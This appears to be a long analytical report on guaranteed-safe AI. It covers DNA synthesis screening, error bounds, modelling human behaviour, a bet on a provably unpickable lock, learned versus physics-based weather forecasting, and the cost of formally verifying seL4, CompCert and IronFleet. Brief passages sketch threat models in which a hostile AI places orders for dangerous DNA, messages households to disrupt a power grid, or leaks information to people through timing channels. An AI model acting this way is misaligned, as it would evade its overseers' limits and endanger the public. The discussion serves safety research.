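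The test would need a very low false-alarm rate. If a virus codes for 30 proteins and human cells display 3,000, there are 90,000 pairs to check. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless pair in 10,000, a harmless virus would raise nine false alarms on average, and almost no harmless virus would pass. For nine in ten to pass, the rate would have to fall to about one in a million, and the model would still have to catch every dangerous pair. Ammann concedes that simple binding between proteins is too broad a measure, because many useful drugs also bind to human cells. She proposes building a stock of antibodies against each potentially threatening protein, and refusing to synthesise only those fragments for which nobody can find an antibody. She also says that all of this is beyond current capabilities.

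The screen also covers only one route to harm. Dickson's examples include someone using gene editing to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells, which would bypass the cell-entry test. Ammann has shown that a useful question about viruses can be far smaller than "simulate a human body", but biologists still can't reliably answer the smaller question, and people want a broader one answered.

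### Choosing what to build

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro answers that engineers don't have to model whatever happens to exist, because they decide what to build. Chip designers follow layout rules that make electrical behaviour regular enough for them to reason about ones and zeros instead of electric fields. Software people sometimes object that no method can verify every possible program. Omohundro replies that engineers don't need one, because they can write programs they know how to verify.

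He takes the same approach to DNA. He says he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe for humans, although in 2023 they wrote of designs that would be "provably safe for humans". They assumed a whitelist of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up. The maker of a DNA synthesizer would then have to prove only that the machine can't produce any sequence that isn't on the list, even if a hostile AI is placing the orders.

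This is far easier to prove, because comparing two sequences takes no biology. The board must judge the biology of each sequence without a proof, and the machine rejects any sequence the board hasn't yet considered. In the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a list of projects for the field, Hatfield-Dodds asked as an exercise what a world model and specification for a biology lab might look like if they had to block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. A whitelist does badly on this exercise, because researchers often want sequences that nobody has made before.

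Design rules are also weaker when the designer may be hostile. Better theory has cut bridge failures to under 0.4 per cent per decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. Critics reply that the rules work because bridge builders want their bridges to stand, and that someone who wanted a collapse could probably satisfy every rule and still get one. Chips have already suffered attacks of this sort. In Rowhammer, a program reads some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip, which is impossible in the digital model. Omohundro uses Rowhammer to argue for models that include the physics of the chip. That is reasonable, but it means a simplification that was sound for accidents may not be sound for an adversary.

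### How long a guarantee lasts

Suppose a model is wrong at any step with probability at most 0.001, whatever happened before. A policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality for as long as the model holds, so over *n* steps it is safe with probability at least 0.999ⁿ. This bound is 0.90 over 100 steps and 0.37 over 1,000. For a heater controller that acts every ten minutes, 1,000 steps is about a week. The true probability of safety may be higher, because a model can be wrong without anything bad happening, but the proof doesn't guarantee more than this bound.

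To promise 0.90 over a whole year, the engineers would need the chance of error at each ten-minute step to be about 2 in a million. They could hardly establish that by observation. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below 1 in *N* takes about 3*N* trials without an error, which here means 1.5 million steps, or more than 28 years. The rate also has to stay the same during that time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives itself for a million miles without a test driver intervening. That record suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but the estimate is no longer reliable if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Figures like 2 in a million have to come largely from understanding the mechanism, which is why the successes are in fields with mature physics.

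A model can also be perfectly sound and lose its usefulness because its predictions spread out. Let *x* be the gap between the real state of a system and the predicted state, and suppose that

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

The number *a* determines whether the system magnifies or shrinks an existing gap, and *w* is a disturbance. The engineers know only the disturbance's maximum size. If the gap starts at zero, its largest possible size after *n* steps is 0.1 × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹).

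| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5 | 116 |
| 100 | just under 1 | 10 | about 13,780 |

With *a* = 0.9, each step removes a tenth of the old gap and adds at most 0.1, so the gap never exceeds 1 and a guarantee can last as long as the model holds. With *a* = 1.1, a specification that tolerates a gap of 2 holds for only 11 steps. Cutting the disturbance to a tenth through better modelling extends the guarantee only to 31 steps.

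Who is right about initial conditions depends on the value of *a* in the same equation. If *a* is 0.9, a starting error of 10 shrinks to about 0.05 after 50 steps, so Ammann is right that engineers can do without precise data. If *a* is 1.1, a starting error of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 over the same period, so Dickson's worry is justified. Systems dominated by chaotic dynamics, which Ammann excludes, magnify small errors in this way.

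Engineers can sometimes change *a*. If a controller measures *x* at every step and pushes back by 0.2 times the reading, a system with *a* = 1.1 behaves like one with *a* = 0.9. Even if each reading is off by up to 0.05, the gap never exceeds 1.1. This is a small example of Omohundro's advice to design for verification, and it requires a sensor, a control strong enough to push back, and a system that responds in time. A grid operator has all three for many faults, but nobody has them for an epidemic.

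Ammann also suggests verifying each plan over a short period and then verifying the next one. If the operator measures the state again each time, this effectively limits the gap between the predicted and actual states. With *a* = 1.1 and a new measurement every ten steps, the error never exceeds 1.6. Repeated verification alone doesn't protect against a wrong model, because a new proof in the same model has the same 0.001 chance of error per step. A runtime monitor has to detect the error early enough for the backup controller to recover.

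### People

People are the hardest thing to put in a world model. Nobody has equations for their behavior, so engineers can assume that a person may take any action in a given set, and prove safety against the worst one. The usefulness of the guarantee then depends on which actions the set includes.

When two cars travel at 30 metres per second, one behind the other, a safe gap can be proved without modelling the psychology of the driver in front. If the front car can slow by at most 8 metres per second every second, it needs at least 56 metres to stop. If the rear car reacts within half a second and then slows by at least 6 metres per second every second, it needs at most 15 + 75 = 90 metres. A gap of 34 metres is therefore always enough, whatever the driver in front does with the pedals. But if the model also allows steering and the cars are on an ordinary two-way road, an oncoming driver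 can cross the centre line half a second before meeting the verified car, and no following distance prevents the crash. A sound verifier would have to reject almost every trip. To get the car moving, engineers have to assume that oncoming drivers stay on their own side, so the guarantee doesn't cover some of the drivers most likely to kill someone.

A crowd's behavior can be easier to model than an individual's. Ammann says the approach fits poorly where the outcome depends on individual actions that the law of large numbers can't average out. Suppose each of a million households is boiling a 2-kilowatt kettle with probability 1 in 20. If they act independently, total demand is about 100 megawatts and will almost never differ from that by more than 3 megawatts. If the model instead allows any combination of household choices, the grid operator has to prepare for 2,000 megawatts. The tighter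 bound depends entirely on the independence assumption, which fails when a televised football match reaches half-time. It could also fail if a powerful AI could send messages to the households.

Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the proposal, expected that the simulations in such a scheme would have to cover human behaviour, economics and politics as well as hard science. He worried that simulating hundreds of millions of intelligent agents might require a prohibitive amount of computation.

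One commenter on Ammann's post sketched a sound overapproximation of human psychology. It assumes that no message of fewer than *N* bits can corrupt a person, and that beyond that limit the person might do anything. If each answer from the AI carries one bit, people must stop after *N* answers. The commenter also noted that nobody knows a safe value of *N*, that a thousand hostile bits in a minute are probably worse than a thousand in a year, and that an AI might leak extra bits through how long it takes to answer. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so if *N* were 1,000, the AI could send the equivalent of ten short text messages in total. That might be enough for an AI that only proves theorems or approves designs, but a model this cautious rules out an assistant that talks to people.

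### A bet on a lock

Ammann's replies did not persuade Hatfield-Dodds. In his comment on her post, he complained that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the agenda is feasible, but use the need to control near-future AI in general to argue that it is important. He granted that different people often make the two arguments. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Goldhaber thought it was unfair to use that word less than a year after the paper appeared, and pointed to projects that already had funding.

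The two men had a bet on one such demonstration. Among the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed in August 2024 was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", and staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist.
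- Otherwise, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
- If it is unclear whether anyone really manufactured the lock, or if nobody makes a credible attempt to pick it, each gives half his stake to charity.
- The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys that resist picking.

The team that runs the forum LessWrong agreed to settle disputes. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of success above about 9 per cent. Goldhaber later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much someone might achieve with AI tools alone.

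A lock is a small device whose physics has long been understood, but its specification has to cover what people might do to open it. One commenter asked whether a motorised key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Omohundro's preferred design would separate the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a picker learns nothing by probing. *The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, 2026) describes a similar lock built by Shane Wighton, an engineer who runs the channel Works By Design, in which turning the key moves the whole mechanism out of reach. In response to Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026), published two weeks later, a reader argued that operating any lock must change something inside it, such as how its weight is distributed, which a sensitive enough instrument could detect from outside.

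Wighton's lock doesn't settle the bet, which is about a design with a formal proof. If Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 because nobody tried to design one, that would be little evidence about overapproximations. The strongest evidence against hand-built world models would be somebody picking a lock that has a valid proof.

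## Does the success of learned weather models count against explicit world models?

The atmosphere is the largest physical system that people model in detail every day, and it is where learned models have most clearly overtaken hand-built ones. Weather services have run physics-based forecasts since the 1950s. From about 2022, neural networks containing no equations of motion began to match those forecasts, and then to beat them. This is one of the best examples a critic of explicit world models could cite, and it is strong evidence that learning predicts the weather better on average. It is much weaker evidence about guarantees, because nobody had ever proved a useful error bound for the physics-based models that the networks beat.

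### How the two kinds of forecast work

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. Suppose the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second, and the air is 1 degree cooler for every 100 kilometres further west. In an hour the air moves 36 kilometres, so a box in its path cools by 0.36 degrees. A supercomputer does this calculation for every box, along with many others for pressure, sunlight and condensation, a few minutes of weather at a time.

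Many forecasters regard the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as the best model of this kind. Its boxes are about 9 kilometres wide and stacked in 137 layers, according to Kocsis and Baran's *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026). That makes more than 800 million boxes. A thundercloud can be smaller than one box, so scientists write approximate formulas for the combined effect of clouds and other small features.

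Every forecast needs a starting state. Weather stations, balloons and satellites observe only parts of the atmosphere, so forecasters adjust a recent short forecast to fit the new observations and call the result an analysis. Because small errors in the analysis grow, they also run the model about fifty times from slightly different starting states, and this set of runs is called an ensemble. If 20 of 50 runs have rain in Paris on Thursday, the forecast chance of rain is 40 per cent, before any correction.

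A learned weather model replaces the equations with a neural network. ECMWF's own, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), uses a coarser grid of about 30 kilometres and 13 levels. If x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at hour *t* and *f* is the network, a forecast runs

x(t+6) = f(x(t), x(t−6)), then x(t+12) = f(x(t+6), x(t)),

and so on, with each output becoming an input to the next step. A ten-day forecast applies *f* 40 times, which takes two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor, as Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, report.

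The training data come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. Scientists run one version of a physics-based model over past decades, correcting it with observations as they go, to produce a complete and consistent record of the atmosphere. Most learned weather models use ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5. Moldovan and colleagues trained AIFS on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, adjusting its weights to reduce the average squared error of its six-hour forecasts. They then trained it on chains of forecast steps, increasing from one to twelve, so that it learned to forecast from its own imperfect output.

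### Ahead on average

By 2023, learned models from technology companies and universities were matching or beating the IFS, ECMWF's physical model, on standard scores. ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that both versions' errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of the physical model. By comparison, the November 2024 upgrade to the physical model improved its ensemble's upper-air scores by several per cent, the largest gain from any upgrade since 2011.

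The lead is not universal. Kocsis and Baran compared the two ensembles' forecasts of surface wind at 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025, and the physical model was substantially better at every range. Correcting each forecast statistically, using its recent errors, closed much of the gap. Haiden and Chevallier, by contrast, report the technical advisers' finding that AIFS leads on surface wind, especially over Europe and flat terrain. The learned model's 30-kilometre grid blurs hills and coasts that the physical model's 9-kilometre grid can partly resolve, which may be why the learned model did worse at individual stations.

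ECMWF has kept its physical weather model alongside its learned one, and it upgraded both on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The learned model, AIFS v2, now also forecasts waves and snow cover. Its wave-height errors are about 10 per cent lower than those of the new physical model, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2*.

NOAA, the US agency responsible for weather forecasting, also runs both physical and learned models. It built its learned model by further training Google DeepMind's GraphCast. For a 16-day forecast, the learned model uses 0.3 per cent of the computing resources that the physical model needs. NOAA also combines 31 physical and 31 learned forecasts into a hybrid ensemble. ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that the hybrid outperforms both the physical and the learned ensembles on most major measures.

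Learned models forecast the paths of tropical cyclones well but persistently underestimated their strength, as Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. NOAA's learned model also underestimated storm strength when it went into service. In August 2026 Google DeepMind published a model in *Nature* that forecast both well. Its developers trained it on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of path, strength and wind structure were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). Its average error three days ahead was about 100 kilometres in position and 11 knots in wind speed.

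The model has kept its lead in live use. In September, Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that the model's track forecasts had been the most accurate of the season so far, better than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. A month later, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. Conventional models had at first forecast a track towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's had forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

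### Weather outside the record

A model can have a good average score and still forecast badly on the days that matter most. The usual score, root-mean-square error, also favors smooth forecasts, as McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extreme Weather Bench*. It penalizes a forecast twice for predicting the right storm at the wrong time, once for the storm it missed and once for the storm that didn't come, but only once for predicting no storm at all.

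*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), tested learned models on weather beyond anything in their training data. For each calendar month in each of 244,450 land grid cells outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any later value beyond one of these limits counted as a record. If the hottest August reading in a cell was 38 degrees, a reading of 39 in August 2020 was a heat record by 1 degree. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

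Zhang and colleagues compared HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, with the learned models GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fudan University's FuXi. Over all the data for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most forecast ranges, and all three learned models beat it on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three at nearly every range. The gap was widest for forecasts a day or two ahead and narrowed beyond five days.

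The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. They forecast too little heat for heat records and too little cold for cold ones, as if their forecasts were softly capped near the old record. They also forecast too few records. HRES had a much milder bias for heat and wind, and its error for cold hardly changed with the size of the record. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 2018, and again when they defined records by a moving 31-day window instead of the calendar month.

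Testing forecasts only on days when a record occurred can mislead, because a forecaster who predicted a record every day would do well. To guard against this, the researchers also counted false alarms and separately tested the cases where the forecasts exceeded the old record. HRES did better on both checks.

They attributed the result to the fact that a network learns from past weather, while the equations of motion hold whether or not a temperature has occurred before. Sebastian Engelke, a co-author, said in KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) that physical laws ensure reliable forecasts in states nobody has yet observed. If that were right, it would be a strong argument for explicit world models, because a safety case often concerns such states.

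### The same test on newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested three learned models from 2023, each of which produces a single forecast. They thought learned ensembles would probably have similar trouble with records, since these train on the same data. In a talk in May 2026, they said they were still evaluating such ensembles. Two other groups published their evaluations in October, and both found that learned ensembles did better than the physical ensemble on heat records.

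Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the earlier comparison was unfair. Suppose the evidence implies a 60 per cent chance that the temperature in three days will be 38 degrees and a 40 per cent chance that it will be 42, and the old record is 41. A network trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 39.6, because that has the smallest expected squared error. It won't forecast a record, even though its inputs imply a 40 per cent chance of one. An ensemble can express that chance by having 20 of its 50 members reach 42.

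Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, against the IFS ensemble on heat over land during 2022. They used the IFS ensemble both in its raw form and after a standard statistical correction. The results below are for forecasts three days ahead, except for the share of records that exceeded every ensemble member, which covers all the forecast ranges they tested.

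| Ensemble | Gain over raw IFS, all temperatures | Gain over raw IFS, chance of a record | Records above every member | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IFS | – | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Corrected IFS | 14% | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 17% | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The last column shows whether users can trust the stated probabilities, and an ideal ensemble would score 1. Records occurred about one and a half times as often as the raw physical ensemble implied. On 19 July 2022, the day Britain first reached 40 degrees, London was hotter than any member of the physical ensemble had forecast three and a half days earlier.

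This was a weaker test of extrapolation for WeatherNext 2, because Wessel and colleagues defined records against the years 1979 to 2017, but the version of the model that produced these forecasts had trained on data up to 2021. Some of the 2022 "records" may therefore have had precedents in its training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, avoided this problem by counting only 2022 values beyond every value from 1979 to 2021. They tested four learned ensembles, three of which had trained on nothing later than 2019, on forecasts two to ten days ahead. They also measured how far each record lay beyond the old one, in units of the local year-to-year variation.

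The learned ensembles beat the physical one on heat and cold at almost every forecast range and almost every margin by which a record was broken. Their advantage shrank at longer ranges. As the margin grew, their advantage increased for heat but decreased for wind. So the claim that learned weather models fail beyond their training data no longer holds for temperature, though there is less reason for confidence about the most extreme winds.

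Even a forecast that perfectly predicts the average of the possible outcomes will underestimate how extreme records are, and by more for bigger records. If half of the variation in temperature is predictable, such a forecast will average about 5 degrees above normal for days that turn out 10 degrees above normal, and about 6 for days that turn out 12 above. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore say that the growing errors Zhang's group found don't prove a failure to extrapolate. They are right that the pattern alone isn't proof, but far more than half of the variation is predictable two days ahead, so this effect should be fairly small at that range.

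Averaging also can't explain why HRES had smaller errors on records. In the example with 38 and 42 degrees, a physical forecast that was one fair draw from the two outcomes would be right on 40 per cent of the days when 42 arrives and 4 degrees too low on the rest. Its root-mean-square error on those days would be 3.1 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the average forecast. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage over the 2023 models on record days. It may have been real skill, which the newer networks have since matched, or it may have come from the data used as the truth.

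The choice of reference data strongly affects these results. Zhang and colleagues repeated their count for 2020 using ECMWF's operational analysis in place of ERA5. The number of wind records rose from 53,345 to 338,235, and of cold records from 32,991 to 109,155, possibly because the analysis has finer detail. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts and found that changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking of the models. The two October papers also disagree about the physical ensemble. Wessel's group, using the operational analysis, found that it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven's, using ERA5, found that it forecast too many of the most extreme ones.

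Local records are also only mildly novel. A temperature that has never occurred in London in July may be common in Madrid, so a network trained on global data has many examples of such days. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. None of these tests shows how a learned model would behave in an atmosphere unlike any on Earth since 1979.

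### What the learned models still take from physics

Learned weather models contain no equations of motion, but people still depend on a physical model to build and run them. The training data come from a reanalysis, which fills the gaps between observations with a physical forecast. The game-playing programs Sutton cites could generate their own training data, while weather networks have mostly learned from a record that physicists had already cleaned and completed.

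The starting state usually comes from a physical model as well. AIFS begins each forecast from the IFS analysis, and this caused a problem in 2026, when ECMWF prepared a new version of its physical system and the analysis changed substantially. Clare and colleagues report that AIFS v1 made surface temperature errors up to 20 per cent larger when started from the new analysis. The new analysis was meant to be better, but it differed from the data the network had trained on. The developers found the problem in testing, before the change went live. Retraining AIFS on several months of the new analysis removed it, except for a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic. A network inside a safety system would need the same testing whenever one of its inputs changed.

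Developers also add physical rules to the network itself. The version of AIFS before the one Moldovan and colleagues describe sometimes forecast negative rainfall, or more rain from convection (rising warm air) than rain in total. The developers fixed both errors with a final layer of simple functions, which prevents them whatever the network's weights are. One function replaces any negative total with zero. Another limits the convective share to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the total. If the network outputs a total of 4 millimetres and a convective share of 1.3, the layer lowers the share to 1 and the forecast is 4 millimetres of convective rain.

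This is a guarantee about a learned model, and like MuZero's list of legal moves, it comes from an explicit rule at the output. The rules also improved the rainfall forecasts by up to 12 per cent. Moldovan and colleagues' other results support Sutton's view, since most of the improvement in upper-air forecasts came from adding training data.

### Forecasting straight from the observations

ECMWF has been working on a way to forecast without the physical model. *GraphDOP* (2024) described a network that learns only from observations to forecast several days ahead, whereas earlier work of this kind had mostly aimed at the next few hours over a limited area. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues explain in *AI-DOP* that they want to avoid training on reanalysis because it uses only part of the information in satellite measurements, and a network trained on it has the same limits.

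GraphDOP takes twelve hours of readings from satellites and ground instruments, converts them into an internal representation on a grid, and predicts what the same instruments will measure over the next twelve hours. It can also predict readings for places with no instrument. It learns without reanalysis data or physics-based forecasts.

Boucher and colleagues compared the learned model's forecasts for June 2022 with instrument readings. For temperature at 2 metres above the ground in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, its error started at 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the IFS at the same resolution, and it remained more accurate until the fourth day. For surface wind it was more accurate for all ten days. Higher in the atmosphere it roughly matched the IFS for the first 24 to 36 hours and was less accurate after that. Winter forecasts had larger errors, which the developers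 attribute partly to a shortage of suitable observations, such as snow measurements.

Forecasters don't yet rely on GraphDOP, and its developers still borrow quality-control tools from the physics-based system. But the results weaken the reply that learned weather models only compress what physicists worked out. If GraphDOP's forecasts of the upper air catch up, weather will be a clearer example of the bitter lesson, because a network will have learned the behaviour of the atmosphere directly from measurements.

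### Explicit models without guarantees

A guaranteed-safe design needs a bound on how wrong its world model can be, so the forecasting skill of learned weather models does not by itself count against explicit world models. Neither learned nor physics-based weather models have a proven bound of any practical use. The physics-based models are therefore also poor evidence for proponents of guaranteed-safe AI. They are explicit and extrapolate from known laws, but their users judge them by past performance, just as users of learned models do.

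Writing the equations down did not produce a bound, because the starting state is uncertain and the formulas for clouds and other small features are approximations. Nobody has proved how far off those approximations can be. For example, the May 2026 upgrade of the IFS replaced formulas that had left heavy rain stuck in one place for too long in its forecasts. Moldovan and colleagues note that numerical models obey equations that keep mass and energy in balance, which learned models don't do by default. This makes a forecast consistent with itself but not necessarily accurate, since a forecast can conserve mass perfectly and still put a storm over the wrong city.

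An ensemble doesn't supply a bound either, because it is a sample. If the true temperature and 50 members were all fair draws from the same distribution, the truth would be the highest or lowest of the 51 values about 4 per cent of the time. For daily forecasts at one place, the temperature would fall outside the whole ensemble about 14 days a year. With 1,000 members, the number Google DeepMind now uses for cyclones, this would happen less than once a year. These figures are a best case because they assume a perfect ensemble.

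Someone could try to prove a bound for a learned model directly. Suppose a proof showed that one six-hour step of the network never magnifies a difference between two starting states by more than a factor of 1.2. An initial error of 0.1 degrees could then grow to at most 0.21 degrees in a one-day forecast, but the limit for a ten-day forecast would be 147 degrees, which is too large to be useful. Even the one-day limit would apply only to the difference between two of the network's own forecasts. To bound the distance from the real atmosphere, the proof would also need a limit on the network's own error at each step, which people can only estimate from past forecasts.

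Explicit models are still easier to read, which helps when something goes wrong. When the IFS produced too much stationary rain, its developers could look for the cause in a known part of the code and rewrite it. With learned models, people often can't tell why a forecast is good. DeepMind's cyclone model can forecast a storm's strength on a 28-kilometre grid, much coarser than specialists thought necessary, and the company says it is an open question how the model does this. A learned model can also score well while misrepresenting the atmosphere. In AIFS v1, the air high in the tropics rose and sank too fast. Clare and colleagues corrected this in v2 and found that the correction did not directly improve the scores.

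Today's learned weather models belong on level 1 of the ladder of world models, with other trained black-box simulators. A physics-based model is much easier to audit, but it falls short of level 4, which requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws. The history of weather forecasting suggests that learned simulators will predict better than detailed hand-built ones wherever there are decades of good data. It isn't evidence about whether people can write down coarse limits that always hold, because forecasters weren't trying to do that.

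Coarse limits are often easy to find. For example, a 500-megawatt wind farm always produces between 0 and 500 megawatts, so a grid operator who must never run short of power can keep 500 megawatts of other supply ready and be safe in any weather without a forecast. But this is expensive. With a good learned ensemble, the operator could keep only enough in reserve to cover all but one hour in a thousand, which on most days would be far less than 500 megawatts. If the ensemble's probabilities were right, shortfalls would total about nine hours a year. Both the saving and the nine-hour figure depend on the learned model, and the nine-hour figure is based on the ensemble's past accuracy, not on a proof.

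## What did it cost to verify large systems by hand?

People have carried explicit models through to machine-checked proofs most often in software. Software suits the method better than weather or viruses do, because people wrote the thing being modelled. Before AI systems began to write proofs, several teams recorded how long the work took. Their figures show how much labour it takes to build models and proofs by hand under fairly favourable conditions.

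### Three projects

A microkernel, the small core of an operating system, controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof in Isabelle that the microkernel's C code never does anything its abstract specification forbids. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash or loop forever, whatever the programs running on it do.

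A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so a faulty one can undo a proof about the source code. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, presents CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, with a machine-checked proof of this theorem:

For every source program *S*, compiled program *C* and behaviour *B*, if the compiler turns *S* into *C*, and *S* runs without error and shows behaviour *B*, then *C* also shows *B*.

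Behaviour here means what an outsider can observe, such as whether the program finishes and what it reads and writes. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem vacuously.

In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues at Microsoft Research verified two systems that each run on several machines. IronRSL keeps copies of a service on different machines so that it survives if some fail, and IronKV spreads a large table of data across machines. They proved that each system looks like a single machine to its users, even when the network drops, delays or repeats messages. They also proved that IronRSL eventually answers a client that keeps asking, as long as enough machines keep running and the network eventually delivers messages on time.

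| | seL4 | CompCert | IronFleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 of C, 7,500 of them verified | 42,000, including proof | 5,114 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | in the figure above | 39,253 |
| Person-years | 2.2 for the kernel, about 20 for the proof | 3 | 3.7, including the method |
| Taken on trust | C compiler, hardware, assembly code, start-up code, cache management | Parser, assembler, linker, formal descriptions of C and the processor | Verification tool, .NET, Windows, hardware, a network that doesn't tamper with messages |

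The count of verified lines in seL4 comes from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, and the CompCert figures come from *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). CompCert grew from 50,000 lines and four person-years in *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) to about 100,000 lines and six person-years by 2018, according to Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. The seL4 team later spent about two person-years checking the compiled kernel against its C code, so that users no longer had to trust the compiler.

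The teams worked at similar speeds. Dividing lines by person-years gives about 10,000 a year for seL4, 11,000 for IronFleet and 14,000 for CompCert, or roughly 50 lines per working day. The lines are in different languages, so the match is partly luck, but it fits an earlier finding that effort rises linearly with the length of the proof. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) cites that finding from the same group's previous work. The effort a verification project takes therefore depends mostly on how long the proof has to be.

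### Where the hours went

The abstract specification of seL4 runs to 4,900 lines and took only about four person-months to write. The proof took 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself.

The team did those 11 person-years of work in two stages. They first wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a programming language that translates easily into Isabelle, and proved that the prototype does only what the specification allows. This took 8 person-years. Proving that the C code does only what the prototype allows took less than 3. According to microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), stopping after the Haskell stage would have saved about a third of the total proof effort.

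Proving invariants, which are facts that stay true at every step, took 80 per cent of the effort in the first stage. This was about 6.4 person-years, more than half of the work specific to seL4. The team proved over 150 invariants. Some are simple, such as the rule that only one particular thread is ever marked idle, while the hardest justify shortcuts in the code.

For example, before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to that block. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the kernel keeps a tree of permissions and checks only whether the permission for that block has any others beneath it. This check is safe because of two invariants. Every object in use has a permission pointing to it, and any permission for something inside the block sits beneath the block's own permission in the tree. So if the block's permission has none beneath it, no object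 inside the block can be in use.

After finding the two facts, the team also had to show that no operation in the kernel breaks them, including operations that have nothing to do with memory. A group at UCLA had the same difficulty in the late 1970s. In five person-years they finished 90 per cent of the specification of a secure version of Unix but only 20 per cent of the proofs, and they too concluded that invariants took most of the effort.

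CompCert was easier to specify and divide up than a microkernel. Fisher and her co-authors point out that "the compiled program behaves like the source" is a short specification, while nobody can say briefly what a correct microkernel does. A compiler also works in separate passes that can each have their own proof, whereas the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another.

IronFleet needed about 8 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with 27 for seL4, partly because its programmers left many small steps to an automatic solver. Such solvers had improved quickly. In one test that ran old and new programs on the same 2011 machine, the best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best of 2011 took 40 seconds. Sutton's essay would lead one to expect this kind of gain in general-purpose search. But the solver could still get stuck in a large search, so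 the programmers spent effort hiding definitions from it until a proof needed them.

Of the 1,400 lines that a user of IronFleet has to trust, only 119 state what the two systems should do. Another 591 describe the operating system and the network, so even inside a data centre, describing the surroundings took about five times as many lines as stating the goal.

### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof covers one version of a program. When programmers change seL4, Isabelle re-checks the old proofs and reports which ones no longer work, and people then repair those. Klein and colleagues and their successors reported these cases:

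- A small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify.
- A new system call that combined several existing ones also took a day to write, and repairing the proof took less than a week.
- Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify, about 32 per cent of all the proof effort up to then.
- Reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message, changed less than 5 per cent of the code. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort.

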